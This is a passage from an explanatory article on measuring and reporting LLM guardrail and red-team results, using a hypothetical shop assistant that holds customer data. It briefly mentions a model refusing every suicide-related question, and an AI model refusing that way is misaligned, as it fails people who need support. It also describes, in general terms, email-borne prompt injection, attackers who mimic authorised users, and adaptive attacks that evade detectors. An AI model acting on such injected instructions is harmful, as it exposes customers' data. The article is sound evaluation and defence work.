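The shop could estimate how good its red team is by giving the team a copy of the assistant with a known fault, such as a missing identity check, and seeing how often the team finds a way to get customer data. It would also need to estimate how often the team succeeds against an acceptable version, which is harder. Kaur warns against counting every message as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Repeating it means starting again with another person or another random starting point.

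One confirmed failure also shows that the system is capable of the harm, which clean results can't rule out. If the assistant discloses an address and the team can reproduce the disclosure, later passes don't invalidate that finding unless the system has changed.

### Evidence about the whole system

One successful attack shows that harm is still possible, but a claim that little harm remains needs evidence about the whole system. Wu, Zhang and Yu based an argument about safeguards on this asymmetry in September 2026.

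Someone should check the judge's verdict to confirm that an attack really succeeded. The attack also has to succeed against the complete product, since a prompt that the guardrail misses may still not lead to a disclosure.

The second part holds because a system's total harm is the sum of the harm from every route an attacker can use. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts against the shop in a month, 6,000 through chat and 4,000 through instructions hidden in emails that the assistant reads. The team made 520 attempts through chat, and none succeeded. If the real attempts resemble the tested ones, the 0.57% bound allows for up to about 34 disclosures through chat, and a larger test with no successes would lower that figure. The bound doesn't cover email. If 5% of the email attempts succeed, there will be 200 disclosures that a chat test of any size would miss.

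Some attacks don't involve a suspicious prompt. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) considers attackers who send the same request as an authorised user, claim the same purpose and give the same answers to access questions. If the two cases look identical before the system responds, no safeguard can treat them differently. In the shop, an attacker might know a customer's order number and postcode and ask for the delivery address. A better prompt classifier wouldn't help, so the shop would need evidence about its identity checks, such as how often outsiders can obtain the details customers use to prove who they are.

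Published evaluations often cover only part of the system. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier studies attacked language models without the content filters that usually surround them in a product. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that evaluations of safeguards against biological misuse mostly test the model's own safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

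Testing the model alone can make a product look more vulnerable than it is if the test leaves out a filter that would have stopped some of the attacks, or safer than it is if the test leaves out email. The model's attack success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the product's. Even a test of the complete product may not show which part stopped an attack. For example, a provider's refusals can make an added guardrail look effective.

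The test prompts may also differ from those people send. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. The comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this. Without some evidence linking benchmark prompts to real attacks, zero failures on a benchmark places no limit on the failure rate in deployment, however many prompts the benchmark contains.

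### What tests of single components are good for

Most engineering decisions don't require a claim about the whole system. A team choosing between two filters needs to know which one stops more attacks under the same conditions, and a test of those filters can show that.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that attackers succeeded in 74% of attempts against an undefended model. Adding a guard model reduced that rate to 3%. Five of the six other safeguards did not change the 74% rate by more than the margin of error. These percentages would probably differ in another product with other attackers, but a developer with time to install only one of these safeguards would have a clear reason to choose the guard model.

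Large differences like this one are also less sensitive to the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues tested a second attack that altered the model so it no longer refused requests. All eight judges rated it more successful than the first attack, by margins ranging from 58 to 91 percentage points. The same judges had disagreed about the small differences between models. A team can therefore have some confidence in a comparison if the difference is large and several judges agree on its direction.

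Detecting small differences takes much larger tests. Kaur estimates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. If the shop finds two successful attacks with one guardrail and four with another, it has little reason to prefer either.

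A component test can support a useful safety claim if the claim is limited to what the test covered. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests its detector for unsafe inputs against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt in response to the model's behaviour. The attacks succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The researchers therefore claim only that the detector can catch new kinds of unsafe input from people who aren't adapting their attacks. A developer could reasonably use it to catch careless misuse, while relying on something else to stop determined attackers.

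Regulators can limit their claims in the same way. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't verify many of the safety claims governments now ask for, but it makes an exception for claims about specified inputs, such as robustness to a stated set of prompts. It praises Singapore's AI Verify testing framework for asking for claims of this kind. An outside auditor could check such a claim about the shop's guardrail by rerunning the prompts. To check that the assistant rarely discloses customer data, the auditor would also need access to the account records, the identity checks and a sample of real conversations.

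## How to report guardrail results

Even a claim limited to what a test covered can mislead if the name of the result implies more. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask the same questions about them that a journal club asks about a scientific paper, including what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. A good report of guardrail results answers both questions on its first page.

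### What the name of a metric tells the reader

The "Safety Rate" in *DreamGuard* sounds like the share of runs that ended safely, but it is recall, the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervened at any point before the run ended, even after the hazardous step. On the ASSE-Security benchmark, the Safety Rate was 77.2%, but the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous step in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. Some of the other interventions came at that step, which would still have been in time, and some may have come too late.

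The name "Safety Rate" also hides false alarms. Two versions of DreamGuard with parts removed reached a Safety Rate of 100%, but they also intervened in 73.7% and 92.0% of the safe runs. The paper reports the false alarms next to the Safety Rate and treats both versions as failures, but someone who saw only the Safety Rate would pick one of them as the safest.

In a further test with a working agent, the Safety Rate seems to mean something else. DreamGuard scored 72.92% on 48 unsafe cases, or 35 of 48. The agent with no guardrail scored 18.75%, or 9 of 48. Under the published definition that score should be zero, because there was no guardrail to intervene. The figure presumably includes cases in which the agent did nothing harmful on its own. Plainer wording would have made the difference visible:

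| Published result | Plainer wording |
|---|---|
| Safety Rate 77.2% | The guardrail intervened at least once in 77.2% of unsafe benchmark runs and in 9.8% of safe ones |
| Safety Rate 72.92% | 35 of 48 unsafe test cases counted as safe with the guardrail, and 9 of 48 without it |

Reporting the counts also lets readers judge how uncertain a result is. The runner-up, TS-Guard, scored 32 of 48, only three fewer than DreamGuard. A 95% interval for DreamGuard's score runs from about 59% to 83%. The researchers repeated the test with three random seeds, but they used the same 48 cases each time, so the repeats don't reduce the uncertainty from the small sample.

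Counts also help readers spot mistakes. One of the paper's tables compares how often seven guardrails intervened before the first hazardous step on the SafetyDrift benchmark. DreamGuard's 96.3% matches 26 of 27 runs. Five competitors' figures, such as 87.1% and 16.1%, match whole numbers of runs out of 31 but not out of 27. The table may therefore compare results from test sets of different sizes, which readers can't tell from the percentages without doing this arithmetic.

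### Which scores belong in the same table

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library has a registry of benchmark results that enforces some of this discipline in software. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page in its documentation, two scores are comparable only if they share five things:

- the revision of the dataset
- the label mapping, meaning which of the dataset's labels count as harmful
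- the metric
- the threshold policy, such as a fixed 0.5 or whichever threshold gave the best F1
- the harness, meaning the software that ran the test

The software groups results by these fields and never compares scores from different groups. For example, ToxicChat has two releases, 1123 and 0124, and the software doesn't rank scores on one against scores on the other. It also doesn't put AUCs and F1 scores in the same column.

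When nobody has a result, the score appears as a dash, never as 0, because a recall of 0 means that the guard model caught nothing. Each number is listed with its source, either a link to the page where it was published or the version of the harness used to measure it.

A separate field records contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the data used to test it. The documentation's sample entry covers deepset's detector of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). It lists an F1 of 0.91 and marks the result as contaminated because deepset trained the detector on that dataset, so the score may partly reflect memory of the test items.

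The registry has gaps that a team copying it could fill. The sample entry has no field for the number of cases or the margin of error, so readers can't judge whether two comparable scores differ only by chance. It identifies the test harness only as "published:model-card". If two vendors' entries shared that label, the software would treat their scores as comparable even if the vendors had run their tests differently. Even with strict rules, the registry only compares classifiers on datasets and doesn't record how often a harm occurs in a product.

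### Capping a claim at its weakest support

Comparable scores can still be used to support a claim that is too broad. To limit this, *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule for bounded test environments, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The paper defines fifteen dimensions of evidence, and the claim determines which are necessary. According to the paper, a benchmark can compare systems on a narrow property but can't establish on its own that a deployed system is safe or how it behaves outside the test's protocol.

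The shop could apply the rule with four grades: none, weak, moderate and strong. These grades are an illustration and don't come from the paper.

| Evidence | Claim A: the stand-in flags most suspicious prompts in the saved set | Claim B: the assistant rarely discloses customer data |
|---|---|---|
| The labels record the event in the claim | Strong | Weak |
| There are enough cases | Moderate | Moderate |
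| The tested guardrail is the one in use | Not needed | None |
| The cases resemble current traffic | Not needed | Weak |
| Highest grade the claim can have | Moderate | None |

The cap puts support for Claim B at "none" because the live guardrail never ran in the test, and more labelling can't make up for that. Averaging the grades would make the claim look weakly supported. The cap also helps the team decide what to do next, since adding another 500 saved prompts might raise Claim A to "strong" but would leave Claim B at "none".

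The cap depends on the team honestly listing everything the claim needs. If the team left out the third row, Claim B would rise from "none" to "weak", so an outside reviewer should check the list as well as the grades.

### Recording claims with an expiry date

Evidence that is good enough now may no longer apply in three months. *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026) proposes a record that lists each claim's status, who produced the evidence, and a review date.

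A claim can be supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Supported" applies only to the stated versions, conditions and dates. Evidence has four levels of independence, depending on whether it comes from the team that built the system, a separate team in the same reporting line, an independent function within the organisation, or an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result.

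Srivastava gives an invented example of a customer-support agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check on the server rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the language model outputs. Before testing, the team decides that the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate must be at most 10%. It then forces 25 attempts to issue refunds above the limit. None gets through, but the upper end of the interval is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The team adds an independent authorisation service, and outside reviewers force 60 attempts. None gets through, the upper end is 6.0%, and the claim is supported.

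The record still blocks full deployment because no data from real use support another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. The agent may therefore handle only 5% of tickets for 30 days. A dashboard that showed "0 failures in 60 attempts" would probably have led to a different decision.

Each piece of evidence also lists the components it depends on. In the example, a small edit to the prompt leaves all the evidence valid, but a major update to the language model invalidates the evidence about refunds above the limit, and that claim becomes unresolved again. This is more practical than repeating every test after every change, but the team has to know which components each piece of evidence depends on. Updates to the main model have sharply increased false alarms in guardrails that read its activations, a dependency the team may miss if the guardrail's own code is unchanged.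 Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't model the accumulation of many small changes. A shop that edits its guardrail's policy text every week would need to set its own limit on the number of edits between tests.

As Srivastava acknowledges, nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. A record can follow every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor. The separate fields for status, independence and expiry are useful even to a team that ignores the rest of the method, because each records information that a score alone leaves out.

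### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a set of tests that someone built. It adds that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be, not of its capabilities.

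Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's three priorities for developers who can't do everything at once: defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Anthropic also asks developers to document each test's configuration so that others can reproduce it. Results can change with details as small as the order of the answer options or whether a question is multiple-choice.

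Guardrail reports should measure unnecessary refusals along with harmful compliance. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need support.

Evaluators can also grade whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's approach, in which a model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in a simulated conversation. A model that fails on 1% of replies could fail in nearly 10% of ten-reply conversations, so a report has to state whether its rate counts replies or conversations.

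According to Business Standard, Anthropic also asks developers to distinguish tests that only describe a model's behaviour from causal tests, which check whether a specific change affected that behaviour. Many claims about guardrails are causal. For example, showing that a guardrail reduces disclosures requires comparing the same assistant under the same conditions with the guardrail on and off.

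However, this advice is mainly about whether a model did the right thing with a given input. A guardrail report also has to state whether the main model or the guardrail stopped a request.

### How developers word their conclusions

A report can present its measurements carefully without showing how they support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, makes this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, where a strong performance is a warning sign, and conclude that the models are safe enough. The post argues that the models often seem to perform strongly, and that the companies usually don't explain why the results still indicate safety.

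In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In one exercise on biological threats, no submission scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach the relevant danger threshold, but asks what score would have reached it. Without knowing that score, readers can't check Anthropic's decision or predict its next one.

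Mowshowitz's stronger objection concerns how Anthropic's models affect its own research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a related threshold. A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that after this estimate, Anthropic could not state its conclusion about acceleration with confidence.

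The estimate doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is for a different internal model. He acknowledges this but considers the two models close enough in ability for the estimate to be relevant. Someone has to show how similar they are, as with a stand-in and a live guardrail. A card that stated the threshold, the best estimate with its range, and the model behind the estimate would let readers judge the disagreement.

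### A format with three entries

A guardrail report can avoid most of these problems by giving three kinds of result separate entries: regression tests, which show what changed between releases; the classifier's accuracy on labelled cases; and measured rates of harm in the live system. A team that has no result for an entry writes "not measured" there, so that readers can see the result is missing.

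In the shop's case, suppose the team looks up where "guardrail safety 0.94" came from and finds that it was the stand-in's recall. It also compares the stand-in's verdicts with those of the previous release and finds that 12 changed. The report might then look like this:

| | Regression test | Accuracy on labelled cases | Rate in the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did this release change? | How often does the stand-in agree with the labels? | How often does the assistant disclose a customer's data to someone else? |
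| What ran | Stand-in, new and previous release, threshold 0.5 | Stand-in, new release, threshold 0.5 | Nothing |
| Cases | 500 saved prompts | The same prompts: 100 labelled suspicious, 400 harmless | None |
| Result | 12 verdicts changed: 9 corrections, 3 new mistakes | Flagged 94 of 100 suspicious prompts (94%, interval 88–97%) and 20 of 400 harmless ones (5%, interval 3–8%) | Not measured |
| Who judged | Same labels as in the next column | Support team, from the prompt text | Nobody |
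| Repeat when | Any new release | The stand-in, threshold or labelling policy changes | A first measurement is due before any claim about disclosures |

The 95% intervals cover only chance variation among prompts like those in the saved set. They don't cover the difference between those prompts and current traffic.

Many readers will see only a headline, so the team also needs one that makes sense on its own: "In an offline test, a stand-in for our guardrail flagged 94 of 100 suspicious prompts and 20 of 400 harmless ones. We have not measured how often the live assistant discloses customer data." A shorter headline such as "guardrail safety 0.94" could lead readers to think that the assistant is 94% safe.

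The third entry needs particularly careful wording when there is no harm to report, because a blank cell could mean any of three things. "Not measured" means that nobody looked. "0 of 20,000 conversations" means that reviewers looked and found nothing, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 1.5 per 10,000. "Not applicable" needs a reason, such as the assistant having no access to customer records.

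If the shop later reviews 20,000 conversations and finds three disclosures, only the third column changes. The shop would enter "3 of 20,000 (1.5 per 10,000, interval 0.3–4.4)" there, with the month, the versions of the assistant and guardrail, and a note that reviewers checked transcripts against account records. The 94% recall would stay in its own column, because the new result doesn't measure the stand-in.

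The "what ran" row should show whether a stand-in was a fixed stub, a smaller model or the live guard model on saved cases. If a live rate comes from a classifier's flags, the entry should include the flagged share, the corrected estimate and the error rates used for the correction. Attack tests on the complete product belong in a fourth column because they measure how well the product resists the testers' attacks, rather than accuracy on labelled cases or a rate in live use. That column should include the goals, the number of tries per goal and the judge, since Chouldechova and colleagues showed that these choices can change an attack success rate.

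Counts of blocked messages can also go in the third column if they are labeled as blocked messages. "The guardrail blocked 2,088 messages in September" is a fact about the live system, but saying it "prevented 2,088 harmful messages" would also require evidence that all of them were harmful.

### What careful reporting costs

Labelling usually takes the most work. If a reviewer needs two minutes to compare a conversation with the account records, 20,000 conversations take about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks for one person. Difficult cases take longer because reviewers disagree. In *DreamGuard*, two people independently marked the first hazardous step in the ASSE-Security runs and chose exactly the same step in 79.6% of cases. Resolving the disagreements changed 8.9% of the labels. A small team may reasonably decide that it doesn't have the resources for a live measurement yet, in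 which case it can write "not measured" and still complete the rest of the report.

Keeping the record up to date also takes time, and Srivastava lists the amount of work at scale as unknown. A team can reduce this work by having the test software fill in versions, thresholds and dates, so that people only have to write the claims and check the labels. Length matters less if the headline and table come first and details such as the labelling policy go in an appendix.

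Deciding how much to disclose is harder, because a detailed report can help attackers. If the shop published its threshold, its list of missed prompts and a low recall on messages in Spanish, an attacker would know which weaknesses to try first. Published test prompts can also end up in the training data of later guard models and inflate those models' scores.

Developers already withhold information for such reasons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says its public version leaves out some details, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. All full-time employees, the board and a trust that helps govern the company can read the full version.

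Another option is to show the details to outsiders who can report on them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. With this option, readers have to trust the evaluator instead of checking the evidence themselves, so the public report should at least describe what the evaluator could see.

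Security is a weak reason for publishing only a score, because most of the information in the three entries is safe to publish. An attacker gains very little from learning that a test used a stand-in, that it had 100 suspicious prompts, or that nobody measured the live rate. A company that withholds the threshold and the missed prompts can still publish the event, the counts, the type of system tested and the date.

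### The Workado case

An overstated accuracy figure can also have legal consequences. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, which is close to chance if half of the texts are AI-written. According to the complaint, the model behind the tool was developed to classify academic writing, but Workado marketed it for a much wider range of content.

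The FTC finalized the order in August 2025. Under it, Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence.

The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and it concerned advertising to consumers for a product that isn't a guardrail. It therefore doesn't establish how a company must report a guard model's recall. But guardrail vendors could easily make the alleged mistake, since a classifier can be accurate on the kind of text it was built for and much less accurate on the text customers use it for. If the shop's vendor advertised "94% safe" based on 100 saved prompts, it would first need its record of what ran, on which cases and with which labels, to defend the claim. That record would show that the figure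 was recall.
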